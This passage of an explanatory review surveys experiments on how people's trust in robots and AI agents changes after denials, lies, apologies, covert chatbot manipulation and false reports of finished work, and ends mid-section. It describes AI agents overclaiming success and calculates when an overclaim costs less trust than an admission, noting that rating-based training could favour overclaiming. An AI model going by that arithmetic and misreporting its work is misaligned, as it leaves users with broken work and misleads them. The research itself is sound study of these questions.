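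The overall average implies a figure of about 5.7 for people who heard Echo deny its mistake, compared with 5.05 for those who heard it apologise. The difference is in the expected direction, but Sebo and colleagues do not report it as reliable. It is therefore unclear whether people who trusted Echo less after the denial did so because they thought it was lying or because they thought it was rude, evasive or broken. Echo also said that it didn't know how the freezing had happened, and a machine that can't tell which buttons it has pressed is unreliable even if it is honest.

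The questionnaire could have resolved this by asking participants which of Echo's statements was the lie. Someone can make a promise sincerely and break it later, but an agent can't excuse a false report on finished work that way, because the facts already exist when it reports.

### Apologies and promises of compensation

On every measure of trust, the five responses ranked similarly after both kinds of violation, and the remaining differences could be due to chance. Nagy had expected the best response to depend on the kind of violation, as it had for the accountant and, less clearly, for Echo.

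| Average out of 7 | Moral trust, inept robot | Moral trust, selfish robot | Performance trust, inept robot | Performance trust, selfish robot | Willing to work together again, inept robot | Willing to work together again, selfish robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3.76 | 1.90 | 3.29 | 3.39 | 3.43 | 1.77 |
| Denial | 3.75 | 2.45 | 3.65 | 3.89 | 3.71 | 3.07 |
| Explanation | 3.83 | 2.80 | 3.05 | 3.47 | 2.92 | 2.64 |
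| Compensation | 4.68 | 2.46 | 4.04 | 4.27 | 5.05 | 2.84 |
| Silence | 3.86 | 3.09 | 3.75 | 4.16 | 4.00 | 2.62 |

Compensation worked best. It led to more performance trust than an apology or an explanation, and it made people more willing to work with the robot again than an apology did. The journal version of the study, *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), takes its title from this result. People rated the robot's honesty lower after an apology than after silence. The selfish robot's explanations probably didn't reassure people either, since one of them was that it had found a lot of coins and wanted to keep them.

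The inept robot compensated only with promises to search better and find extra coins for the team, and its score stayed at zero in every remaining round. Participants could see that the promises were false each time the scores appeared. Of all the groups in the experiment, they still gave their robot the highest ratings for moral trust and willingness to work together. Optimistic statements about future work may increase trust in a machine even after several have proved wrong, perhaps because people take them as a sign of good intentions.

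This differs somewhat from an agent falsely reporting finished work, but it suggests that people do not always penalise a machine when its words and results do not match.

In the laboratory, denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did, however the robot had failed. Sebo and colleagues likewise found that people rated Echo warmer after an apology (5.50 out of 9) than after a denial (4.67). Denial may do more harm when a robot is in the room, speaking, than when it is shown as a picture with a line of text. If so, the results from Nagy's online game could be a better guide to AI agents, because people mostly read agents' reports on a screen.

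Some of the variation comes from differences between people. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that people who generally tend to trust robots responded better to apologies. In the shooting game, 20 of the 82 participants said they had promised Echo not to freeze it. Even though Echo broke its own promise, 90% of them never froze it, compared with 52% of the others, and they trusted it more at the end than the others did. Sebo and colleagues suggest that the 20 were simply trusting people. Trusting people may delegate to AI agents more often than others, in which case a random sample would overstate how much trust an agent loses among its actual users.

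### Small groups and hidden motives

The trust game contradicts the other experiments most directly, since breaking a promise lowered trust in the partner no more than running badly did. One reason to be cautious about this result is the sample size, which Alarcon and colleagues themselves say was too small. With 14 or 15 people for each kind of violation, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if that difference is about 1.1 standard deviations or more. An effect as large as that of Echo's denial (0.89) would often have gone undetected, although collecting ratings in several rounds makes detection slightly more likely. Only about seven people saw a robot commit each violation.

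With about 20 people in each of Sebo and colleagues' groups, an observed difference has to be large to count as reliable, so the positive findings tend to be overestimates. The true effect of Echo's denial is probably smaller than 0.81 points.

The other likely reason is that the experiments differ in how much they reveal about the machine's motive. Echo cheered when it froze its opponent, and Nagy's participants saw on the screen that the robot had coins and had chosen to keep them. The partner in the trust game just sent back less money than it had promised. Alarcon and colleagues add that a robot keeping money may have confused people, because robots have no use for it. A lender who can't see what the robot gained might blame the shortfall on a malfunction.

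The red boxes are hard to explain this way. A partner that collected them was visibly working for itself, yet it also lost no more trust than one that ran into buildings. Perhaps the lenders cared mainly about how much money came back, or the groups were too small to show a difference.

People's feelings are consistent with the idea that they find it harder to see a robot as a cheat than to see a human as one. *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* (Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) compared emotional reactions to a human and a robot partner. Violations of integrity or benevolence reduced positive feelings more when the partner was human, and negative feelings were stronger with a human partner overall. Failures of ability affected negative feelings more than violations of integrity did, so a machine's poor work may upset people more than its apparent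 dishonesty.

Ratings in the smaller trust-game study weakly support this. People rated the human's integrity lower than the robot's after a broken promise, but rated the robot's integrity lower after clumsy running. The pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Alarcon and colleagues suggest that people may not have thought the robot could betray them, and may have expected it to run without errors.

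A user who finds the fifteenth file unchanged is in much the same position as the lender. The agent delivered less than it promised, and it didn't celebrate or visibly keep anything for itself.

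## What happens when people learn that a robot or AI system deceived them

The robots in the shooting and coin games broke promises and denied failures. Researchers have also tested lies told for the listener's benefit, hidden cameras, manipulative advice and practical jokes. These experiments suggest which features of a false success report are likely to reduce trust once a user discovers that the report is false.

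The philosopher John Danaher distinguished three kinds of robot deception in his 2020 article "Robot Betrayal". In external state deception, a robot misrepresents or leaves out something about the world. In hidden state deception, it conceals an ability or internal state that it has. In superficial state deception, it suggests an ability or state that it lacks, such as pain. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) later tested how people judge these kinds of deception in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*.

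A false report that "all 15 files are done" is mainly external state deception, because it misdescribes the files. Such a report can also mislead people about the agent, as when an agent reports on a spreadsheet it could not open and so implies an ability it did not have. Danaher expected people to react to a robot's false statements about the world much as they would to a person's, but to feel betrayed if they discovered a hidden ability. If he is right, experiments on human liars should be a reasonable guide to how people react to false claims of success by machines.

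*Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi), a review of 16 experiments on human-robot interaction (HRI), adopts Sætra's criticism of these boundaries. He argues that people infer a robot's hidden states from its visible ones, so the second and third kinds are connected and both can be betrayals. The review also sorts deceptions by whether they benefit the robot, someone else or neither. An overclaim seems to benefit the agent by making its work look finished, and users may care more about that than about whether the false statement concerns the world or the machine.

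### A false warning about police

Rogers, Webber and Howard's "Lying About Lying" (2023) tested what a robot can say after its lie is discovered. In a driving simulation, a robotic assistant lied about the presence of police to influence how fast people drove. According to Esposito and colleagues, 20 people took part in person and 341 online. The robot's instructions were followed by 31% of the online participants and 45% of those in person, who explained that the robot seemed to know more about the situation than they did.

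After the drive, participants discovered that the robot had lied. It then gave one of five responses. Three were apologies that acknowledged the deception: a basic one, an emotional one and one that explained the lie. In the fourth, the robot apologised without acknowledging the deception, and in the fifth it did not apologise. Trust fell whichever response people heard, but in the online version how far it fell depended on the response.

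Esposito and colleagues report the most important comparison inconsistently. They write in the text that trust was significantly lower after the apology that did not admit the lie, but their table lists the *change* in trust as significantly lower in that group, which would mean that trust fell less. The table fits Rogers, Webber and Howard's own conclusion that the apology without an admission preserved trust best.

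A likely reason is that a bare "sorry" does not explain why the robot gave a false warning, so the driver can still blame a faulty sensor. A robot that apologises for deceiving the driver rules out this innocent explanation. In the terms used for the accountant, the driver then sees an integrity violation in what might have been a competence violation.

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 components that research associates with effective human apologies. They include saying "sorry", taking responsibility, showing awareness of the harm, explaining the behaviour, admitting that it was morally wrong and promising to change. The apology that preserved trust best was among the least complete by this standard.

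Preserving trust is not always good for the user, though. Harland and colleagues point out that an apology also conveys information, which the recipient can use to work out what went wrong and adjust their trust. Suppose an agent has reported all 15 files as done and the user finds that one is unchanged. "Sorry about that file" may preserve more trust than "sorry, I reported it as done without checking". If so, that is partly because it leaves out what the user most needs to know, which is that the agent reported work without checking it and its other reports may be wrong too.

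The experiment doesn't show that people trust machines less for admitting failures. The robot admitted to deceiving people, which is more serious than admitting it missed a file, and it did so only after they knew the warning was false.

### Lies that people approve of

Rosero and colleagues ran the study mentioned earlier, in which 498 people each judged one deceptive robot. In the external state story, a robot helps care for a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's. When she asks when her husband will be home, the robot says "soon", although it knows he died about three years ago. In the hidden state story, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest. In the superficial state story, a robot helping a shop worker carry a couch complains that it will be sore the next day. The worker tells it to stop and gets a colleague to take over.

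| Response | Lie to Maria | Secret filming | Pretended soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval, from −100 to 100 | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Average deceptiveness, from 0 to 100 | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Called the behaviour deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Gave one of the common justifications | 58% | 24% | 27% |

People considered the lie to Maria and the pretended soreness about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of only the lie. Their justifications suggest why. Most of those who defended the lie mentioned preventing harm to Maria or sparing her feelings. Almost all of those who defended the couch robot said it was trying to bond with its colleagues, but its complaint also left another worker to do its share of the carrying.

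People don't always disapprove when a robot pretends to have feelings. Esposito and colleagues describe experiments by Winkle and colleagues in which a robot encouraged people to exercise and, in one version, expressed pleasure at working with them. The pretence didn't create extra work for anyone, and most participants thought the robot was either not deceptive or deceptive in an acceptable way. They also found the versions with humanlike conversation more trustworthy than one that stuck to the task.

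These results suggest that users would not approve of a false success report as people approved of the lie to Maria, although both are false statements about the world. The user of an AI agent wants to know whether the work is done and gains nothing from being misled about it. In that respect, a false report is closer to the secret filming, which served someone else's interests against the guest's. About 80% of those who read about the filming thought that someone besides the robot had been deceptive. Of these 129 people, 111 named the property's owner or manager and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator.

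Participants rated their approval of the robot's behaviour, not their trust in it. A relative might approve of the lie that comforts Maria, yet stop believing the robot when it reports that she has had lunch. The participants were also judging written stories in which the robot deceived someone else. In Maria's story, only 110 of 169 people explicitly identified the lie as the behaviour they had rated, so some of the approval may have been for the robot's kindness in general.

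### Warnings during a manipulative conversation

In another experiment, the deception targeted the participants themselves. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, recruited 488 people in the United States to ask a chatbot for advice on a topic of their choice. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which ran on the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to steer people towards a harmful aim without revealing it. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

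Of 488 people, 238 were randomly assigned to receive warnings and 250 to talk to the same chatbot without them. After the chatbot's third reply, the warned group saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and people could open a reply to see the suspect words, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. Everyone in both groups sent between seven and ten messages.

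Participants rated how true they thought a statement on their topic was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those without warnings moved 15.30 points towards the view the chatbot promoted, while those with warnings moved 3.30 points.

The warnings also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Agreement that it had good intentions averaged 5.02 without warnings and 3.51 with them, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. Ratings of how ethical and how reliable it seemed were also lower with warnings, by 0.85 and 0.78 standard deviations. The chatbot had also manipulated the group without warnings, and more successfully, but they mostly did not know it, so they trusted it more.

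People with warnings also rated the chatbot as less capable, by 0.52 standard deviations, and the difference survived a correction for multiple comparisons. Smith and colleagues suggest that these people did not necessarily see the chatbot as less competent, only as less trustworthy in how it used its competence. The lower capability rating does not support the first part of that claim, but the larger drops in ratings of the chatbot's ethics and intentions fit the second. The reliability rating fell more than the ability rating, as it did for the robot that kept its coins.

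A user who learns that an agent overstated its success might likewise doubt its honesty most, its reliability nearly as much and its skill somewhat less. This inference calls for caution because the interface told people that the chatbot was manipulative and gave a motive, so they did not have to decide for themselves whether they were seeing a malfunction. Also, no group saw the same warnings on an honest chatbot, so some of the loss of trust may have come from the alarming warnings themselves.

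People also could not easily have found this manipulation by checking, as they could with a missing file. The labels came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, in which it chose its tactic. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an automated classifier barely agreed with them.

Warned participants said they were less likely to act on the advice, but this difference (0.52) was smaller than those for ethics and intentions. They also largely continued to cooperate. Of the 1,927 messages they sent, 40.5% showed no resistance, 28.4% disputed what the chatbot said, 24.0% asked it to answer differently, and 4.6% challenged its motives. Little can be concluded from their staying in the conversation, because they had to send at least seven messages and the count appears to include those sent before the first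 warning.

### After the debrief

At the end of the experiment, both groups learned that the researchers had prompted the chatbot to manipulate them, and learned its hidden aim. Everyone then rated the advice again for accuracy, balance, bias and helpfulness, and said whether they planned to act on it. The ratings worsened in both groups, and on three of the five questions they worsened more among people who had received no warnings.

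People who had seen the warnings still thought less of the advice than those who had not, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations on all five questions. Both groups now knew about the hidden aim, so the remaining gap must come from how and when they learned of it.

Several explanations are possible. The warned group saw particular sentences exposed one after another, while the other group received a single general explanation at the end. People without warnings had also moved further towards the chatbot's view, and someone who has come to agree with advice may still find it sensible after learning the motive behind it. Similarly, a user who has relied on a false report for weeks might have built so much on it that a late correction changes less than an early one would have. This is a guess, because the second ratings came minutes after the first and concerned advice, not work. Smith and colleagues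 also did not ask people to rate the chatbot's honesty again after the debrief.

Participants answered four questions about AI assistants in general, before the conversation and again after the debrief. The questions covered whether such assistants give competent advice, have users' interests at heart and are honest about their aims, and whether participants would act on their advice without double-checking. Trust fell on all four in both groups, though the fall on the question about users' interests was less clear-cut among people without warnings. The groups differed reliably only on that question, where trust fell further in the warned group (0.32 standard deviations).

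This is some evidence that people who learn of one AI system's deception trust other AI systems less. It fits the idea that a user who catches one false report may conclude that all agents misreport more often than the user had assumed. But nobody in the experiment talked to an honest chatbot, so Smith and colleagues can't separate the effect of the deception from the effect of answering questions about AI just after reading about manipulation. They also asked about AI assistants in general, and participants might have answered differently about an assistant they used every day.

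### A robot that teases

Deception can lower trust even when it is harmless and obvious. Turkish ice cream vendors hold out a cone on a long rod, pull it away when the customer reaches for it, and hand it over after a few more tricks. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, built a robot arm that does much the same with an imitation cone.

The study recruited 91 people and lost one person's data to an equipment failure. Each participant took the cone from the robot twice, in random order. In one handover the robot simply offered it. In the other it first performed five tricks, such as bouncing the cone from side to side, flipping it away from the approaching hand or swinging it through a wide arc. The robot always gave them the cone in the end. Nobody had told the participants to expect deception.

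People found the tricks more enjoyable and engaging than the plain handover. They also rated the robot as more competent, but trusted it less and felt less safe. Esposito and colleagues describe a similar result from Ayub and colleagues, whose 60 participants found a robot more intelligent and entertaining but trusted it less when its movements disguised where it was heading.

Trust probably fell here because people who had just watched the cone vanish three times had good reason to doubt that the next offer was real, rather than because they morally disapproved. A false report of success gives users the same reason for doubt, even if they see no dishonesty in it.

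The ice cream study draws on a theory of humour in which breaking a norm can be funny if people see it as safe. The customer knows within seconds that the vendor is playing, loses nothing and gets the ice cream. By contrast, a user who finds a file unchanged after an overclaim learns of it late, may have lost work because of it, and still needs the edit.

### Lies about the machine's own work

Few of these deceptions concern how well the machine has done its job. Esposito and colleagues reviewed 16 experiments with 2,663 participants in all, and only two of the experiments involved a spoken lie about the outside world that served the robot. One was the rock-paper-scissors robot that announced false results. Researchers have paid more attention to well-meant lies. For example, the dissertation *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?* (2024) explores robots that lie to benefit others.

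The other self-serving lie is the closest to an overclaim. In a 2017 experiment by Wijnen and colleagues, a robot made mistakes, denied them and blamed its human partner. Participants then entrusted fewer tokens to it in a trust game and rated it less trustworthy, friendly, kind and responsible. Their ratings of its intelligence did not reliably change. The accountant's false denial had much the same effect.

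Only 14 people took part, so the study could easily have missed a moderate drop in perceived intelligence. The robot also combined a mistake, a lie and an accusation. Falsely blaming someone is offensive in itself, but an agent that overclaims usually blames nobody. Isolating the effect of the lie would require a comparison with a robot that made the same mistakes and admitted them, and Esposito and colleagues mention none.

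Deception can also reduce trust in a machine's skill when the user can't distinguish it from incompetence. In a 2023 experiment with 37 people, Rossi and Rossi programmed a robot to deliberately give wrong suggestions in a memory card game. Participants thought the robot less reliable and had less faith in its capabilities. A player who turns over the wrong card can't tell whether the robot deceived them or misremembered.

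In most studies, participants also learn of the deception in a different way than an agent's user would. In a 2011 study by Vázquez and colleagues, a robot announced the winners of rounds in a whack-a-mole game. In one mode, it secretly favoured whichever of the quickest players had lost most often. The 24 students found it hard to tell this mode from the honest one. Those who grew suspicious tended to think the robot was malfunctioning. When they learned that it had been lying, they were no less willing to play again.

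The students may have forgiven the robot because the lies made the game more even, or because nobody lost anything important. But in a debrief, participants also learn that researchers programmed the deception, and why. Users don't normally get that explanation. Esposito and colleagues argue that a robot can't technically deceive and is only the instrument of its makers. A participant who has just heard from the researchers can easily agree and blame them instead of the robot. Someone who opens the fifteenth file at home and finds it unchanged has only the agent's report to go on, and has to decide alone whether to blame the agent, its maker or a faulty tool.

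## What admitting a failure costs and saves

An agent that admits it missed the fifteenth file tells the user about a failure they might never have noticed. The user has reason to trust its work less, but also reason to trust its honesty, because it reported something to its own disadvantage. Harland and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Engelhardt and Hansson that found roughly this split. After a robot apologized, people liked it again but only partly regained their belief in its intelligence.

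A machine that admits a failure can still lose some trust in its integrity, because failure alone can lower ratings of honesty, as it did for Nagy's silent robot when it found no coins. An admission can't undo that loss, but it may make the loss smaller than if the user learned of the failure another way.

### A chatbot that corrected its own mistake

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested this with a chatbot called Drew. They recruited 120 people online and randomly divided them into three groups of 40. Drew first made small talk, asking about favourite dishes and sharing its own "tastes". It then moved on to health and repeated a common myth, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who have trouble falling asleep should stay in bed.

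After more small talk, participants learned that the claim was false. In one group Drew corrected itself, in another a chatbot introduced as an expert, Dr. Kerry, corrected Drew, and in the third a webpage did.

| Average on seven-point scales | Drew corrected itself | Dr. Kerry corrected Drew | A webpage corrected Drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew's trustworthiness | 5.59 | 4.79 | 4.76 |
| Drew's expertise | 5.52 | 4.72 | 4.78 |
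| Fall in belief in the false claim | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.61 |

The three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally, but people who heard the correction from Drew rated Drew about 0.8 points higher on both trustworthiness and expertise (roughly 0.6 standard deviations). It made almost no difference whether the expert or the webpage exposed the mistake.

Drew's correction is more like an agent withdrawing a false report than promptly admitting a failure. Drew made the false claim, let it stand for a while and then withdrew it without being challenged. The result suggests that an agent that has reported 15 finished files will lose less trust if it corrects the report itself than if the user learns the truth from a colleague or a failed test.

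Sen and Lee's design can't establish their conclusion that only self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility. Nobody rated Drew's trustworthiness before the mistake, and no group talked to a Drew that made no mistake or whose mistake never came to light. All three groups may have lost trust in Drew, and some participants in the self-correction group said their trust had not fully recovered. The experiment therefore shows how much trust an admission preserves when the error comes out anyway, but not how much trust is lost by admitting an error that would have stayed hidden.

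Part of Drew's advantage may also have come from correcting the mistake well. Drew and Dr. Kerry asked people for their reasoning, challenged it with evidence and invited them to reflect. People who met Dr. Kerry rated its expertise at 5.59, about the same as the self-correcting Drew's. An agent that explains a mistake well shows skill as well as candour, so one that only reports "file 15 not updated" might gain less.

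People's comments suggest that who corrected the false claim also changed how they explained it, even though the claim itself was the same. Several people who heard Drew correct itself took this as a sign of honesty, and one thought that Drew had believed the claim when making it. One person in the expert group decided that Drew had been friendly to hide a wish to lie.

The degrees of freedom imply that the analysis covered about 102 of the 120 people. They had talked to Drew only once and seen it make one mistake, which concerned a widespread myth that anyone might repeat in good faith. An agent that misreports its own work is harder to excuse, because the evidence may be in its log.

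When Drew made the correction, people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.38), but this was not true when Dr. Kerry or the webpage made it (−0.12 and −0.02). Sen and Lee infer that rapport makes an admission more effective. If so, a coding agent that never makes small talk may benefit less from correcting itself, though the evidence is correlations within groups of about 34 people.

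### A firm claim as a commitment

An agent can avoid some false reports by stating its doubts at the start. It can report that it has changed 14 files and is not sure about the 15th, instead of reporting "all 15 files are done". *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, by Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, explains why an error stated confidently should reduce trust more than one stated with doubt, even if neither speaker meant to deceive.

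They argue that a listener who can't check a message needs a reason to believe it. A speaker can provide one by committing to the message, which means accepting a penalty, such as a damaged reputation, if it proves unreliable. Confidence signals this commitment, so listeners have reason to believe confident speakers more readily. But the signal is only informative if listeners do withdraw trust when the message turns out to be wrong, because otherwise everyone could sound certain at no risk.

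On this account, listeners penalise the broken commitment whether the speaker lied or was careless. Even a user who believes that software cannot lie therefore has a reason to react more strongly to a false "all 15 files are done" than to an admission that some are unfinished, because the false claim wrongly signalled that the user could stop checking.

Vullioud and colleagues tested the account in four experiments. In three of them, participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident sender. They were more likely to follow the confident sender, but after the advice proved misguided, they trusted the unconfident one more. In two of the experiments, some participants chose between senders who differed in competence. They followed the more competent sender, who also turned out to be wrong but lost less trust than the confident sender did. People seem to react more strongly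 to a bad message if they accepted it because of the sender's confidence rather than the sender's competence.

### Witnesses who were sure, and why

A commitment can also be reasonable when someone makes it and still turn out badly. In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008), participants chose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Whom they found credible depended on whether the witnesses had been justified in their beliefs, not on confidence or accuracy alone.

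*Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) repeated and extended the study online. Participants read statements by two witnesses, one certain and one not, who identified the same man as a passenger in one of the cars. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6, then again after learning whether the identification was correct, and once more after learning how good the evidence for it had been.

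In the first experiment, with 108 people, both witnesses were wrong but had a good excuse, because the passenger had an identical twin who was also friends with the driver. In the second, with 109 people, both were right by luck, because camera footage showed the passenger had his back to them the whole time.

| What participants knew | Sure, but wrong | Unsure, and wrong | Sure, and right | Unsure, but right |
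|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the statements | 4.38 | 3.79 | 4.42 | 4.03 |
| Also whether the man was the passenger | 2.67 | 4.10 | 4.79 | 4.10 |
| Also how good the evidence was | 4.07 | 3.94 | 3.43 | 3.94 |

The confident witness lost 1.71 points of credibility when the identification proved wrong, while the doubtful one lost none. News of the twin then restored the confident witness's credibility to slightly below where it had started. The confident witness who was right by luck fell to 3.43, below the doubtful one.

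An agent whose editing tool returned a false success message for the fifteenth file resembles the witness misled by the twin, and a user who reads the log may largely forgive its false report. If the agent never looked at the file, it is more like the witness who couldn't see the passenger's face. If people treat agents as they treated the witnesses, they will trust this agent less once they learn that it didn't look, even if the file turns out to be fine. But most users see only the report, so the ratings in the second row apply to them.

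Everyone compared the two witnesses side by side, which probably made the difference in confidence more noticeable than it would be to someone working with one agent. The doubtful witness also hesitated on only one point and was sure about the rest, so the ratings are evidence for expressing specific doubt, not general hesitancy.

A confident error can also affect how people judge the speaker's other claims. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), errors in testimony damaged a witness's overall credibility more if the witness had been confident about them. According to The Psychologist, the errors in one experiment were about what the two witnesses had been doing earlier that day. Participants nevertheless came to find the less confident witness more credible.

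### Confidently wrong answers from a machine

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, found a similar effect with a machine. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer from a simulated AI system and the system's stated confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

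In the control group, the system was right about 70% of the time. It stated 45% to 85% confidence when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. A second group saw the same kind of answers, except that the system got questions 11 to 15 wrong while stating 70% to 100% confidence. Bets averaged about 7 cents in the control group and 5 cents in the second group. The second group also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (78% correct, compared with 89%).

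The control group kept seeing wrong answers, roughly three in every ten, and still raised its bets as the session went on. When a wrong answer came with low stated confidence, participants could win money by betting that it was wrong. An admitted gap helps an agent's user in much the same way, because it shows them which file needs work.

Since people bet on their own judgment, the bets measure how well they thought they could read the system's confidence, more than how skilled they thought it was. The bets are therefore a reasonable stand-in for trust in an agent's reports. But the second group also saw five wrong answers in a row, where the control group would have seen one or two, so part of the lost trust may reflect the system's poorer performance. A third group that saw five wrong answers at low confidence would have separated the effect of the errors from the effect of the confidence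 attached to them.

In a follow-up, a single confident error lowered bets by 0.5 cents, which could be due to chance. Three errors lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, but seven or nine did not lower them further. One confident error did not reliably reduce trust, so the effect is weaker than the idea of diagnosticity would suggest. People may have taken a single error for an ordinary mistake.

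When the system made confident errors only in maths or only in trivia questions, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type of question. They also fell by 0.53 cents on the other type, where the system had made no confident errors.

Trust recovered slowly. People who had seen five confident errors were still betting 5.3 cents after the fortieth question, compared with 6.8 in the control group. But the experiment took less than seven minutes on average, so we can't tell from it whether the effect would last until the next day. Sen and Lee cite a later study by Kahr and colleagues (2024) to support the point that recovery depends on how and when someone addresses the error. Dhuliawala and colleagues' system never acknowledged its errors.

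### When an overclaim costs less trust

An admission lowers performance trust for certain, while an overclaim lowers trust only if the user discovers it. Let $A$ be the trust lost after an admission, $L$ the trust lost after a discovered overclaim and $q$ the chance of discovery. If undiscovered overclaims cost no trust, the average loss from overclaiming is $qL$, and overclaiming costs less trust than admitting whenever

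$$qL < A, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q < \frac{A}{L}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that admitting a failure lowers trust by 1 point and a discovered overclaim lowers it by 3. Admitting and overclaiming then lower trust equally on average if users discover one in three overclaims. Overclaiming lowers trust by less if they discover one in four (an average of 0.75 points) and by more if they discover half (1.5 points).

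The witnesses allow a rough estimate from real ratings. When both were wrong but nobody knew it, the confident witness was 0.59 points ahead of the doubtful one. Once participants knew, the confident witness was 1.43 points behind. Unwarranted confidence therefore pays on average as long as

$$0.59\,(1-q) > 1.43\,q,$$

which is true when the chance of discovery is below about 29%. The closeness to one in three is a coincidence, and the figure applies to witnesses in a written story. But it shows that the break-even point can be high enough to matter, especially since users find false reports of success hard to notice.

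An undiscovered overclaim may also increase trust, because it looks like good work. If it adds $G$ points, overclaiming costs less trust whenever

$$q < \frac{A+G}{L+G}.$$

With $A=1$, $L=3$ and $G=0.5$, the break-even point rises from 33% to 43%. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) describes research in which people at first preferred job applicants who exaggerated a crucial skill to more modest ones. Once the exaggeration became known, people passed over the applicants who had exaggerated, although the others were no more skilled.

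The chance of discovering a false claim of success also depends on how confidently it is made. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, gave people advice on judging strangers' weight from photographs. When people could see how accurate the advisors were, they gave confident but inaccurate ones low credibility ratings. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisors kept their influence whether they were accurate or not. The more confident an advisor was, the less interested people were in buying the advisor's performance record. A machine's confident "all done" may similarly make people less likely to check its work.

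These incentives can favour optimistic agents even if nobody intends to mislead users. If a developer asks users to rate an agent's work as soon as they receive it, $q$ is close to zero, so admitted gaps lower the ratings while most hidden ones do not. Training an agent to earn high ratings would then push it towards overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues suspect that graders who can't verify an agent's work already have this effect.

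Developers could lower the break-even point by reducing how much trust an agent loses when it admits a failure. If users learned to expect and value admissions, and each one lowered trust by only 0.3 points, overclaiming would lose less trust on average than admitting the failure only if the chance of discovery were below 10%. Sen and Lee cite work by Bluvstein and colleagues (2024) in which agents that corrected their own errors seemed more capable than agents that made none. If that holds for delegated work, an admission might not reduce trust at all.

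### Costs that the break-even point leaves out

The calculation includes only trust, and what preserves trust in the agent may harm the user. Suppose a missing file takes five minutes to fix if the agent admits it, but three hours if the user finds it after other work depends on it. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the user loses an average of 45 minutes to each overclaim, even if the undiscovered gaps do no harm. That is nine times as long as the fix takes after an admission, even though the agent loses less trust by overclaiming.

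Undiscovered gaps often do cause harm, though. A user who doesn't know about a gap may also trust the agent too much and delegate something more important next time, when a failure would do more damage.

The calculation treats each report separately, but most users work with the same agent repeatedly. If an agent overclaims after ten failures and the user has a one-in-four chance of discovering each false claim, the chance of discovering at least one is 94%. If the user then checks everything, $q$ rises to 1, and each further overclaim loses 3 points, compared with 1 for each admission. Overclaiming therefore works best with users who never check or who leave before they find out.

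$A$ and $L$ should include trust lost over time, not only on the first day. If a discovered overclaim does the same initial damage but that damage lasts twice as long, the break-even point falls from one in three to one in six.

### When an admission does little good

An admission can be too vague to help. If the machine says only "Some files may need attention," the user has 15 files to check. In a useful admission, the machine names the file that did not change, explains that the editing tool timed out, warns that the program will fail without the edit and offers to try again. These details match several components of an effective apology that Harland and colleagues list.

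An agent might lose less trust when a vague overclaim is discovered than when a precise one is. In experiments by Tenney and colleagues, people who had made overconfident statements seemed worse than cautious people once their poor performance was revealed. People who had shown the same overconfidence through tone or posture still seemed better than cautious people, unless their manner clearly referred to a claim that could be proved false. The researchers' explanation is that people can more plausibly deny what they never put into words. An agent has no posture, but it can word its claims vaguely. "The update went smoothly" is harder to disprove than "I updated and tested all 15 files".

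Admissions of possible failure carry little information if an agent makes them after nearly every job. Suppose an agent fails one job in five and warns of possible gaps after 90% of its failures and 80% of its successes. A warning then raises the chance that the job failed only from 20% to 22%. If the agent warned after only 5% of its successes, a warning would raise the chance to 82%. Unnecessary doubt can also reduce users' later earnings. In one group studied by Dhuliawala and colleagues, the system gave five right answers with only 10% to 40% confidence. People in that group later earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group and 4.0 in the group that saw five confident errors.

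If an agent admits a failure only after the user has found it, the user learns nothing new about the file and little about the agent's honesty, because a dishonest agent might also admit what it can no longer hide. Drew corrected itself without being challenged, so its higher ratings can't show how people respond to an agent that admits a failure only when the user confronts it with an unchanged file.

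Admitting a deliberate breach can make matters worse, as it did for the accountant when nobody yet knew whether she was guilty. An agent that reports "I knew the file was unchanged and marked it as done" admits to dishonesty, while one that reports "I missed one file" admits to poor work.

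## How long the loss of trust lasts and what repairs it

Trust can recover from a large fall within an hour but take months to recover from a small one. People who had heard the robot Echo celebrate breaking its promise retaliated more at their first opportunity, but not at their second. People who had seen warnings about a manipulative chatbot still had a lower opinion of its advice after the debrief, though the researchers followed them for only a few minutes more.

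### A money game with and without a lie

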